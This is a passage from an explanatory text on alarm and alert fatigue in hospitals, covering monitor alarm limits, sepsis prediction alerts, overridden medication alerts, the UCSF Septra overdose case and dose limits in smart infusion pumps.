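Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, found that staff in three Swedish emergency departments took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. It took an extra 128 alarms an hour to add one second to the high-severity time, but only about five to add one second to the low-severity time. Staff facing more alarms therefore seem to have kept responding quickly to the urgent ones, although confirming an alarm does not mean that someone examined the patient.

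Video and monitor records can show how often alarms needed action and how long staff took to respond. They can also show that slow responses and frequent alarms occur together, but not that one causes the other, because nobody assigned alarm rates to nurses at random. They provide even less evidence about harm, because only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in the larger Philadelphia study were actionable, too few to tell whether delays injured patients.

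### Wider limits and longer delays

A hospital can reduce alarms by changing the limit that triggers them or by delaying the sound. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Alarm Management* describes a calculation based on more than 150,000 hours of stored data from general wards. Lowering the oxygen limit from 88% to 80% would have removed 88% of the alarms, and adding a 15-second delay would have removed 71% of the rest, for a total reduction of about 97%. Stored data cannot show what would have happened to a patient whose oxygen stayed at 82% with no alarm.

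Mammone (2014), in *Effect of Nursing Interventions on Physiologic Monitor Alarm Rates*, tried a smaller change with real patients, comparing two neuroscience intensive care units. One unit lowered its oxygen alarm limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the alarm delay from 5 to 15 seconds, while the other kept the old settings. Oxygen alarms fell from 0.85 to 0.30 an hour per patient in the first unit and rose from 0.81 to 0.90 in the second.

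The nurses would hardly have noticed the change, because each patient's monitor still produced 6.25 audible alarms an hour, compared with 6.73 before. This drop did not differ significantly from the change in the other unit. The first unit also introduced better electrodes and skin preparation, but these did not reduce the share of critical arrhythmia alarms that were false. That is not surprising, since poor signals caused few of the false alarms in Drew's study.

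Mammone concluded that the new oxygen settings were safe. Cardiopulmonary arrests on the unit fell from four in the six months before the change to two in the six months after it, and episodes of acute respiratory compromise fell from two to one. These counts are reassuring but far too small to rule out an increase in harm. Each group also had only one unit, so random assignment gave little protection against other differences between the units.

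The possible harm from such a change is easier to calculate than to observe. If a patient's saturation falls steadily from 92% by one point a minute, it reaches 90% after two minutes and 88% after four. Including the longer delay before the alarm sounds, the new alarm comes 2 minutes and 10 seconds later than the old one. On the Philadelphia ward, the median response took 9.8 minutes. If fewer alarms led nurses to respond three minutes faster, the patient would get help sooner despite the later alarm, but if response times didn't change, the patient would wait longer. Whether wider limits are safer therefore depends on how they affect nurses' response times, which the observational studies leave uncertain.

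A study of default oxygen limits in children's hospitals concluded that changing them could reduce non-actionable alarms but left clinical outcomes to future research, according to Healio's *Changing defaults could help hospitals reduce pulse oximetry alarm fatigue* (2023). *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit where staff switched off several arrhythmia alarms, added a 10-second delay to oxygen alarms and trained the nurses. These changes were not enough to improve alarm fatigue.

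Limits set for each patient could avoid part of the trade-off. Raising the heart rate limit to 150 for the patient with atrial fibrillation would have removed most of the 15,433 heart rate alarms without affecting anyone else. But a nurse has to remember to raise the limit and to restore it later. Drew and colleagues suggest that the monitor propose a higher limit when a patient's average heart rate stays above the current one, and the default limit again once treatment has brought the rate down. But a patient who is slowly getting worse also has a rising average, so the nurse would need to know why the average had risen before accepting a higher limit.

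The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, requires them to manage alarms. From 2014 they had to make alarm safety a priority and identify their most important alarms, and from 2016 they needed policies and procedures, according to Healthcare Facilities Today's *Joint Commission 2014 National Patient Safety Goals released* (2014). Since 1 January 2026, the requirement has been NPG.01.05.01 in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025): "The hospital improves the safety of clinical alarm systems." OR Manager reported in *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025) that the new goals replaced the National Patient Safety Goals without adding requirements.

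### Two early tests of sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Early antibiotics can save lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, have many other causes. Prediction software calculates a sepsis risk score from vital signs, test results and other entries in the patient's record.

Many US hospitals used a sepsis model supplied by Epic, which makes their record software. In 2021, independent researchers published a test of it on 38,455 hospitalisations. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without it, and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

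Together these figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis, and that the model flagged 22 of these and missed 44. It also flagged about 159 hospitalisations without sepsis. An alert raised the probability of sepsis only from 6.6% to 12%, and the absence of an alert lowered it only to about 5%. The model's d′ was about 0.5, compared with 2.9 in the example of 1,000 decisions. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alerts but missed more cases, and it was already missing two-thirds of them.

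The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) did much better in a study published in 2022, though on a different measure. The study covered more than 590,000 patient encounters at five hospitals, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

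The TREWS study compared patients whose alerts got a quick response with patients whose alerts did not. All of them had alerts, so the comparison cannot show how many would have died without the system. Clinicians may also have confirmed alerts fastest when the diagnosis was obvious or the ward was quiet, and both could improve survival. The researchers adjusted for differences between patients but did not assign the speed of response at random. TREWS may well save lives, and the low positive predictive value in the Epic study does not contradict the lower mortality in the TREWS study, because the two results measure different things.

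### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Few evaluations measure more than accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 systematic review of emergency care, found that only three of 11 studies, including the TREWS study, measured what happened after clinicians received the alerts. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) covered AI support of all kinds and found live or prospective tests in eight of 20 studies. Successful adoption depended more consistently on how well a system fitted the record software and the staff's work than on the algorithm's accuracy alone.

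Boussina and colleagues compared sepsis care before and after an emergency department introduced an alert for nurses. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital deaths among sepsis patients fell by 1.9 percentage points, and that staff completed the recommended set of early treatments 5 percentage points more often. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the alert's effect from the effects of other changes at the same time, such as staff training or a general improvement in sepsis care.

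The best-controlled evidence is a single-centre, cluster-randomised trial in Thailand, which assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. The 2025 review reports significant benefits to patients in two of its three outcome studies, apparently the two observational ones. The trial therefore supports the claim that alerts speed up treatment but does not establish whether they prevent deaths.

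### What the alert adds

The Thai result also gives an idea of how often an alert tells staff something they didn't already know. In usual care, about 60 of every 100 sepsis patients received antibiotics within the hour, so an alert could change little for them. With the alert, about eight more did, and 32 still did not. By three hours the gap had narrowed from 8.3 to 5.5 percentage points, which suggests that some of the extra patients would have received antibiotics a little later anyway.

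A model whose inputs include orders for blood cultures or antibiotics can detect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis instead of the disease itself. Such an alert counts as a hit in a test of accuracy, but it is a nuisance to the doctor who placed the order. For example, if doctors had already begun treating half of the 22 patients whom the Epic model flagged correctly, only 11 of its 181 alerts, or 6%, would have been both correct and new to the doctors.

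Earlier alerts are more likely to arrive before the doctor has acted. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* mentions reported lead times of 4 to 12 hours before clinical recognition. But the patient shows fewer signs of sepsis that early, so the prediction is less certain and harder for a doctor to check. Conflict alerts that look too far ahead have the same problem. A model's apparent accuracy also depends on how researchers count early alerts. They may score each patient once or each hour separately, and they have to decide how early an alert can come and still count as a hit. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of such choices.

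A system can also require clinicians to confirm or dismiss each alert. This makes alerts harder to overlook, and the TREWS result depends on clinicians having confirmed alerts promptly. The review time per patient with sepsis depends on the positive predictive value. If each of the Epic model's 181 alerts took five minutes to review, clinicians would spend about 15 hours per 1,000 hospitalisations, or 41 minutes for each of the 22 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. That could be worthwhile if all 22 were still untreated, but if only 11 were, clinicians would spend 82 minutes for each untreated patient.

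## Medication alerts when a doctor places an order

Unlike a sepsis alert, which concerns a disease the doctor may not have considered, a medication alert concerns an order the doctor has just written, usually for a reason. It is therefore useful only if it raises something the doctor has not taken into account.

### How the software checks an order

When a doctor enters a drug, a dose and a frequency, the software checks the order against several sets of rules. The dose rules give a normal range, which may depend on the patient's age, weight or kidney function. The allergy rules compare the drug and chemically related drugs with the patient's recorded allergies. The interaction rules list pairs of drugs that can be harmful together, and the duplication rules flag a drug that is the same as or similar to one the patient already takes.

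Interaction alerts become more likely as the medication list grows, because the software checks a new drug against every drug the patient already takes. Suppose the database lists 5% of all drug pairs as interacting. For a patient on 10 drugs, the chance that an eleventh triggers at least one alert is about 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%.

Hospitals often buy these rules from a vendor, which has to cover many hospitals and many kinds of patients. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* explains that vendors lack ready access to the clinical details that give an interaction its context, so they rate it for a generic situation. According to PSNet, developers have also been reluctant to remove alerts for fear of liability if a patient is harmed without one. Since vendors face this risk while doctors have to deal with the useless alerts, vendors have reason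 to set tighter limits than a hospital would choose for itself.

Eye surgeons told EyeWorld (2017), a trade magazine, that they receive alerts about heart rate and blood pressure when they prescribe eye drops, because the rules also cover forms of the same drugs that act on the whole body. One surgeon regularly entered "Benefit outweighs risk" to get past a message about using a drug four times a day. Suppressing the message took considerable effort, partly because the data came from an outside vendor.

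At two hospitals in Saudi Arabia, decision support software generated 323 medication alerts for every 100 drugs ordered for inpatients and 38 for every 100 ordered for outpatients, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Staff overrode 95% of all the alerts.

### How often doctors override alerts

Articles on alert fatigue often state that doctors override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. The range comes from van der Sijs and colleagues' 2006 review of 17 papers, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*. All 17 predate the 2009 law under which the US government subsidised electronic records, so the range describes early systems. Recent articles still repeat it, sometimes with the wrong source. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a December 2025 review, credits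 it to Phansalkar.

Newer reviews have found similar rates. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. For interaction alerts alone, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an average of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). The most recent estimate, from O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, is lower, at 79.8% (interval 73.0% to 86.7%).

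Neither average is a good estimate of the override rate at a particular hospital. In the 2024 analysis, essentially all the variation among studies reflected real differences between them rather than chance. Override rates in the 2025 review ranged from 55.4% to 95.7% across studies.

### When an override is the right decision

A high override rate may mean that doctors are ignoring good advice or that the advice is poor. To find out which, researchers ask pharmacists, doctors or nurses to read patients' charts and judge whether each override was appropriate. Typical acceptable reasons are that the patient has already tolerated the drug or that the doctor will monitor the patient as the alert recommends.

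Poly and colleagues found that the share of overrides reviewers judged appropriate depended heavily on the type of alert. For allergy alerts, it was usually more than 80%. For interaction alerts, it ranged from none in one study to more than 80% in others, and for kidney function alerts, from 12% to 87.5%.

Two studies in their review, one of intensive care patients and one of outpatients, show how misleading an override rate can be.

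| Interaction alerts | Intensive care | Outpatients |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts overridden | 91.9% | 60.2% |
| Overrides judged appropriate | 82% | 12% |
| Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts | about 17 | about 53 |

Doctors in intensive care overrode many more alerts but made about a third as many inappropriate overrides. Some of that difference may come from the reviewers' criteria, which each research team wrote for itself. Reviewers within a study agreed closely with one another, but reviewers in another study might have reached different verdicts.

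Many appropriate overrides are responses to nuisance alerts. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, only one interaction alert in 11 justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The others were irrelevant or concerned problems that the patient's clinicians were already addressing. Doctors had not acted on the alerts that did justify action, and the researchers did not know why.

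Few studies have followed patients to see whether overrides led to harm. Only five of the 23 studies in Poly's review did so, and all five found that inappropriate overrides were associated with more adverse drug effects. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that only five of 44 studies reported clinical outcomes. They also note that the most common reasons doctors give for overriding alerts, such as "Will monitor", provide little insight into alert fatigue, since a doctor can select one without reading the alert.

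### Overload or learned irrelevance

Two explanations of alert fatigue lead to different remedies. If clinicians are overloaded, with more information than they have time to sort, a hospital should send fewer uninformative alerts or simplify the work. If they have stopped noticing an alert after seeing it many times, which is called learned irrelevance or desensitisation, the hospital should retire old alerts or change how they look.

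Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested both in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 326,000 alerts for drug interactions and allergies and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. About a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts and a quarter of the reminders were repeats for the same patient within the same year.

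Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders. But acceptance fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Ancker and colleagues interpret this as support for the idea that overload comes from complex work and uninformative alerts rather than from a large number of patients.

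However, repeated alerts could lower acceptance even when clinicians are not overloaded. A clinician who has decided that an interaction is acceptable for a patient has no reason to decide differently when the same alert returns. When clinicians overrode a drug alert the first time, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. Low acceptance may also lead to more repeats, because a reminder that a clinician ignores is likely to reappear at a later visit.

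Ancker and colleagues tested desensitisation on a much smaller scale. They followed six new reminders, expecting acceptance to peak early and then decline. Only a flu vaccination reminder for older patients followed that pattern, and its acceptance probably declined because some patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. The result is evidence against rapid desensitisation to a new reminder. It does not rule out a general habit of dismissing messages, because a typical clinician was receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year before the new ones were introduced.

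It also does not show that drug alerts keep their effect. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so acceptance could hardly fall further. Other evidence points towards a decline. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which the response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* cites another in which clinicians overrode 86.3% of allergy alerts and the override rate rose over time. The two explanations probably apply to different alerts.

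Timing is another possible explanation. The New York reminders generally appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, hospital clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts at that moment because they had opened the record for another reason. A clinician who does this may not be overloaded or desensitised, and might accept the same reminder a few minutes later.

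### A 39-fold overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease was admitted to the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital for a colonoscopy. He needed one tablet of the antibiotic Septra (trimethoprim and sulfamethoxazole) but received 38½. Robert Wachter, a UCSF physician, later reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*. PSNet cites the overdose as an example of alert fatigue.

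Salber recounts in *Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT* that the error began when a pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to re-enter the order so that the dose would be 160 milligrams. The resident typed 160, meaning the total dose. But the software had kept the unit from the original order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so it multiplied 160 by the boy's weight. The number of tablets implies that he weighed about 38.5 kilograms and that the total dose was about 6,160 milligrams.

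The software detected the overdose and displayed an alert. The resident had many unfinished tasks and other sick children to see, and colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts". According to EyeWorld, she assumed this one was not clinically significant and clicked out of it. The order then went back to the pharmacy with a doctor's signature.

Nobody in the pharmacy stopped the order. KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) describes the satellite pharmacy as too busy and prone to distractions. A robot dispensed the tablets, so nobody had to count out 39 packages when the boy needed only one.

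The nurse had worked at the hospital for 10 months and was covering an unfamiliar ward. She had given the antibiotic only as a liquid or into a vein. The dose seemed large to her, and she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the scanner confirmed that the order was for 39 tablets, as The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he had no reason to object. Hours after taking them, he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

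Several people and machines handled the order after the resident signed it, but their checks were not independent. Four independent checks that each missed one error in ten would together miss only one in 10,000. In this case, the resident's signature made the order look correct to the pharmacy. The barcode scanner compared the tablets with the order, which was already wrong, and the scan removed a doubt that might have prevented the overdose.

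The resident's override was therefore one of several causes. The hospital's investigation also identified the complexity of the ordering software and a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer. A different design could have prevented the error without relying on anyone to heed an alert. The software could have required the resident to choose the unit again, or displayed "38½ tablets" next to the dose. It could also have enforced a hard limit far above any plausible dose, as infusion pumps can do for intravenous drugs.

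### Sorting alerts by severity

Sorting alerts into tiers by severity would have given the resident more reason to read this one, because her screen would have interrupted her only for serious dangers. Software might block the most dangerous orders, interrupt the doctor for serious risks and display minor ones without requiring a response.

Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared interaction alerts with and without tiers. According to *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*, doctors accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the software used tiers and 34% where it did not. A hard limit would produce 100% acceptance even if nobody read the message, so that figure alone cannot show that tiers made doctors pay more attention.

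Even an alert rated severe may not be useful. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* evaluated 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software had rated "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. Prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, so about one reviewed override in 40 led to a change.

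One combination of two types of blood thinner accounted for almost half of these alerts. The researchers attributed false positives partly to an overly broad screening interval, which can cause software to report an interaction between two drugs that a patient never takes at the same time, for instance when a doctor stops one blood thinner and starts another. The rules also did not use test results that would have identified patients at high risk.

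Tiers also require agreement on what "severe" means. The experts who developed the criteria for high-priority interactions wanted the rating to reflect the benefit of using both drugs as well as the risk. One argued that an interaction should count as more severe if the doctor has an easy alternative, since the patient then gains little from taking the risk. Vendors would struggle to apply that standard because the alternatives depend on the patient.

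### Removing and filtering alerts

A hospital can also switch off alerts that rarely help. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after staff removed irrelevant interaction alerts, so the share of alerts they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%.

The acceptance rate can rise after a hospital removes alerts even if no one becomes more attentive. Suppose pharmacists accept 7 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they would have overridden anyway. They still accept 7, but the rate rises from 7% to 14%. Removing the alerts saves them time whether or not their attention improves. To show that it also restores attention, researchers would need to compare responses to the same important alerts before and after the change.

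Repeated alerts are an obvious target for suppression. In the New York records, clinicians accepted only about one in 1,000 repeats of a drug alert they had previously overridden, so suppressing those repeats would have changed very few orders. But they accepted hardly any drug alerts at all, so almost any alert would look safe to remove by this measure. A repeat can also become important if the patient's kidneys have deteriorated since the first override. Software could limit suppression to periods when the relevant test results are stable.

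Information about the patient can help identify other unnecessary alerts. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, the odds that a clinician would accept an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had taken the drug before. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) applies similar reasoning to allergies by looking for evidence in the record that the patient has tolerated the drug. For a patient who has taken penicillin several times without a reaction, the more useful step may be to correct the allergy list, which would prevent the alert on every later order.

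Machine-learning filters can learn from a prescriber's past responses which alerts that person is likely to override, and then hide them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, reports that single-site studies have shown this to be feasible. Feasibility is a modest standard, because where doctors override 90% of alerts, a filter that hid every alert would predict their responses correctly 90% of the time.

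A filter trained on overrides also reproduces the doctors' mistakes. In the outpatient study in the table above, doctors overrode about 60 of every 100 interaction alerts, and reviewers judged about 53 of those overrides inappropriate. A filter that predicted the overrides perfectly would hide all 60 alerts, including the 53 that doctors should not have overridden. If the resident in San Francisco routinely dismissed dose alerts, such a filter might have hidden the one about the Septra. Training on reviewers' judgements would avoid the problem, but reviewers would first have to examine thousands of charts, and their criteria vary.

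### A trial of a nearly hard stop

A hospital can make alerts harder to override instead of making them rarer. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this in a randomised trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. They studied alerts for the interaction between warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic from the San Francisco case. Taking both can cause serious bleeding.

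The researchers assigned 1,981 clinicians either to a nearly hard stop, which they could override only by taking a substantial extra step, or to standard practice. The desired response, not reordering the drug within 10 minutes, followed 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the nearly hard stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group.

The trial began in August 2006. The university's review board, which oversees the safety of research participants, stopped it early, in February 2007, because four patients whose clinicians had the nearly hard stop had to wait for a drug they needed immediately. Two were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, the delays did not harm any of the four.

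If clinicians with the nearly hard stop had responded like the control group, they would have left the drug off after about 26 of their 194 alerts instead of 111. The stop therefore changed about 85 decisions and delayed treatment for four patients, or about one delay for every 21 changed decisions. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled and how dangerous the delays were. The trial measured prescribing rather than bleeding, and four delays are too few to show how dangerous such delays are.

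Unlike the methotrexate rule, the warfarin rule had no exception that a doctor could confirm in one step. Some patients urgently needed one of the drugs despite the interaction, and a fixed rule could not identify all of them in advance. A safer version would need a quick override for those patients, but clinicians treating other patients could then use it too, which would reduce the stop's effect on prescribing.

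## Infusion pumps with soft and hard dose limits

A nurse usually enters the dose for a continuous drug infusion into a pump, and a typing error can reach the patient within minutes. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) describes a patient who received 60 times the intended dose of nitroglycerin, a drug that widens blood vessels. The order was in micrograms per minute, but the pump was set to micrograms per kilogram per minute.

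"Smart" pumps check for such errors. A hospital committee agrees on dose limits for each drug and type of ward, and staff load them into the pumps as a drug library. The nurse can then program any dose inside the limits without interruption. About 88% of US hospitals had smart pumps by 2020, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Smart Infusion Pump Interoperability* (Borrelli, Lucaci and colleagues, 2025).

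### One infusion in intensive care

Suppose a 70-kilogram patient has dangerously low blood pressure. The doctor orders norepinephrine, which narrows blood vessels, at 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute. In this invented example, the hospital's intensive care library has an upper soft limit of 0.5 and an upper hard limit of 2.

The nurse selects the ward type, the drug and its concentration (64 micrograms per millilitre), then enters the patient's weight and the dose. The pump calculates

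rate = (0.1 × 70 × 60) / 64 ≈ 6.6 millilitres an hour

and starts without an alert. An hour later the patient's blood pressure falls again and the doctor raises the dose to 0.6. This crosses the soft limit, so the pump displays an alert. The nurse checks the order and confirms the dose, and the pump runs at about 39 millilitres an hour.

Suppose the doctor had written the first order as 7 micrograms per minute, which is the same dose for this patient. A nurse who typed 7 into the per-kilogram field would be requesting 70 times the intended dose. That is above the hard limit, so the pump would not start.

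After a hard stop, the nurse can correct the entry or program the infusion outside the drug library. The Joint Commission's *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021) includes both options in its definition of a hard stop. (DERS, or dose error-reduction software, applies the limits.) Outside the library, in what manufacturers call basic mode, the pump delivers whatever rate the nurse enters without checking the dose, so the hard limit no longer applies.

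### Who sets the limits

The Joint Commission recommends that hospital leaders give one team or department responsibility for the drug library. ISMP's *Guidelines for Optimizing Safe Implementation and Use of Smart Infusion Pumps* (2020), as summarized in NursingCenter's *Medication Safety* (2022), recommend that the team draw on several professions, update the library at least every three months and have a second person independently check each entry. A nurse can often adjust a bedside monitor's limits for one patient, but changing a pump's limits means changing the library for everyone on that type of ward.

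The team starts from published dose ranges and what the hospital's doctors order. For drugs whose doses doctors adjust according to their effect, such as norepinephrine, *Safe Use of Smart Pumps* from Hospital Prescriber's Letter advises that the limits cover the whole range of likely adjustments. Otherwise nurses would receive alerts during ordinary treatment.

A revised limit protects patients only after it reaches the pumps. The Joint Commission advises hospitals to set aside pumps that miss an update until staff can load the new library. A 2022 ISMP article, summarised in PSNet's *Safety considerations for challenges when using smart infusion pumps*, lists out-of-date libraries and missing dose limits among the causes of errors.

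An opinion article in Pharmacy Times (2024) argues for national libraries of dose limits, because drugs carry the same risks everywhere. Shared limits would spare hospitals much duplicated work, and small hospitals could benefit from larger ones' data. But a badly chosen limit would spread to every hospital, and a specialist unit would still need exceptions.

### How a bad limit appears in the logs

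Pumps log alerts and what the nurse did next. *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors* describes logs from a large hospital in Riyadh that record every attempt to use a dose outside the permitted range, every cancelled infusion and how the user resolved each alert.

Suppose the norepinephrine log shows 400 soft-limit alerts in a month, nurses overrode 392 of them, and nearly all the doses were between 0.5 and 0.7. The soft limit is then within the normal treatment range. Raising it to 0.7 would remove most of the alerts, and a dose of 1.0, which a nurse could enter by misplacing the decimal point in 0.1, would still trigger one.

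When a hard limit is too low, the pump refuses entries and nurses then run the infusions in basic mode. Use of basic mode can also reveal gaps in the library. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, nurses ran 11–16% of infusions in basic mode, and discussions with them showed that the library lacked many of the fluids they were using.

A limit that is too loose is much harder to find than one that is too tight, because the pump logs no alert for a dose within the range. A committee that reviews only alerts will see many reasons to loosen limits and few to tighten them. After it loosens a limit, the alert rate will fall even if the new limit no longer catches dangerous entries. To find loose limits, the committee has to look at medication errors and compare its ranges with those of similar hospitals, both of which the Joint Commission recommends.

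### Alerts in 13.7 million infusions

Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), who work for the pump maker Baxter, analysed the largest recent set of pump data in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*. The logs came from 90 institutions that used one type of pump between 2014 and 2020. Nurses programmed 96% of infusions through the drug library.

Besides soft and hard dose limits, these pumps limit how much a nurse can change the rate in one step. Doubling norepinephrine from 0.1 to 0.2 could trigger an alert even though both doses are well within the dose limits. The following rates are calculated from the study's totals.

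| Type of alert | Alerts per 1,000 library infusions | Share overridden | Alerts per 1,000 infusions that count as "good catches" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 22 | Not possible | 22 |
| Soft limit | 95 | 94% | 6 |
| Large change in rate | 195 | 98% | 4 |

Most alerts came from rate changes, which nurses often make on purpose. Souza and colleagues think high override rates are often a sign of alerts that nobody needs to act on, but their data did not include the drugs or the reasons for overrides, so they could not tell how many of the 3.7 million overrides were mistakes.

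A "good catch" is an alert after which the nurse changed the program, and hard limits account for 68% of them. This figure overstates the benefit of hard limits because the study counts every refusal as a good catch, even when the limit was badly chosen and the nurse then gave the same dose in basic mode. A good catch from a soft limit does reflect a nurse's decision to change something, though the nurse might have noticed the error without the alert.

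The rate of good catches ranged from 1.4 to 10.6 per 100 infusions across institutions. A high rate could mean that the limits work well, that nurses make more programming errors, or that the hard limits are too tight.

### Whether the limits reduce errors

Rothschild and colleagues (2005) tested pump alerts in *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps*. They switched the alerts on during some periods and off during others for cardiac surgery patients at one hospital. Across 744 admissions they found 180 serious medication errors, and the error rate did not differ significantly between the on and off periods. While the alerts were on, staff bypassed the pump's drug library about a quarter of the time.

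A drug library can prevent fewer errors when staff bypass it. If dose limits could have stopped 20% of the serious errors, but a quarter of infusions bypassed the library, the limits could have reduced serious errors by at most about 15%. With 180 errors split roughly evenly between the conditions, the study would have needed a difference of about 25% to reach statistical significance. It therefore rules out a large benefit from the pumps as staff used them then, but not a modest one.

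Bypassing the drug library can be rare. Wetterneck and colleagues (2006) audited a hospital two weeks after it introduced smart pumps and found that nurses used the library for 99.6% of drug infusions. *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control*, a review of infusion errors, reports that about three alerts a day led nurses to reprogram a dose.

Log-based studies tend to be more favourable than Rothschild's trial. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) cites a two-year study by Larsen and colleagues that credited smart pumps in adult intensive care with preventing 1,136 errors. Such totals have no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of the errors someone would have caught anyway.

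In a later study, *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* (Schnock, Dykes and colleagues, 2017), observers at 10 US hospitals with smart pumps compared infusions with the orders. PSNet reports that they found at least one error in 60% of infusions. According to the Joint Commission, bypassing the pump or its library accounted for about 10% of the errors and policy violations, so full use of the library would not have prevented most of them.

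Lyons and colleagues (2018), in *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, observed 2,008 infusions in 16 English hospital trusts. They found errors in 11.5% of infusions, and deviations with less potential for harm in 53%. Only 23 infusions (1.1%) had a potentially harmful error, and the reviewers expected none of these to prolong a hospital stay. Error rates were similar with and without a smart pump.

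Because harmful errors are so rare, these studies could easily miss an important benefit. A limit that prevents one fatal overdose in 100,000 infusions would be worth having, but a study of 2,000 infusions would almost certainly not detect its effect. Evaluations of attempts to improve pump use have the same problem. IVTeam, a website for infusion specialists, reports that when Schnock and colleagues later introduced a set of safety measures in nine hospitals, errors fell overall but the rate of potentially harmful errors did not change.

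### Errors inside the limits

Many errors involve doses that would be reasonable for another patient. If the nurse in the example types 0.4 instead of 0.1, the patient receives four times the ordered dose and the pump gives no alert, because 0.4 is a normal dose for a sicker patient. Lowering the soft limit to 0.3 would catch this error, but the pump would also give an alert for every patient who needs 0.4.

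The pump also cannot detect which drug is in the bag. If the nurse selects norepinephrine but connects a bag of another drug, the pump applies norepinephrine's limits. The pump raises no alert if it is programmed correctly but connected to the wrong patient, or if the doctor mistakenly ordered a dose that falls within the limits.

In a 2005 study of ordinary pumps, Husch and colleagues found 37 infusions at the wrong rate and 14 of the wrong drug, and judged that smart pumps would have prevented only one of these errors, according to *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)*. ECRI, a US organisation that evaluates medical devices, estimated in 2013 that drug libraries could have prevented 28% of infusion problems. This estimate was higher, but it was based on reported problems, and staff may be more likely to report a massive overdose, which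 a limit would catch, than a modest deviation, which it would not.

The drug library adds opportunities for error. A nurse can choose the wrong entry from a list of similar names, or leave a pump on the adult intensive care settings after a patient moves to another ward. PSNet's *Human-based errors involving smart infusion pumps* describes a review that classifies library errors as a hazard introduced by the technology.

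### Linking pumps to electronic orders

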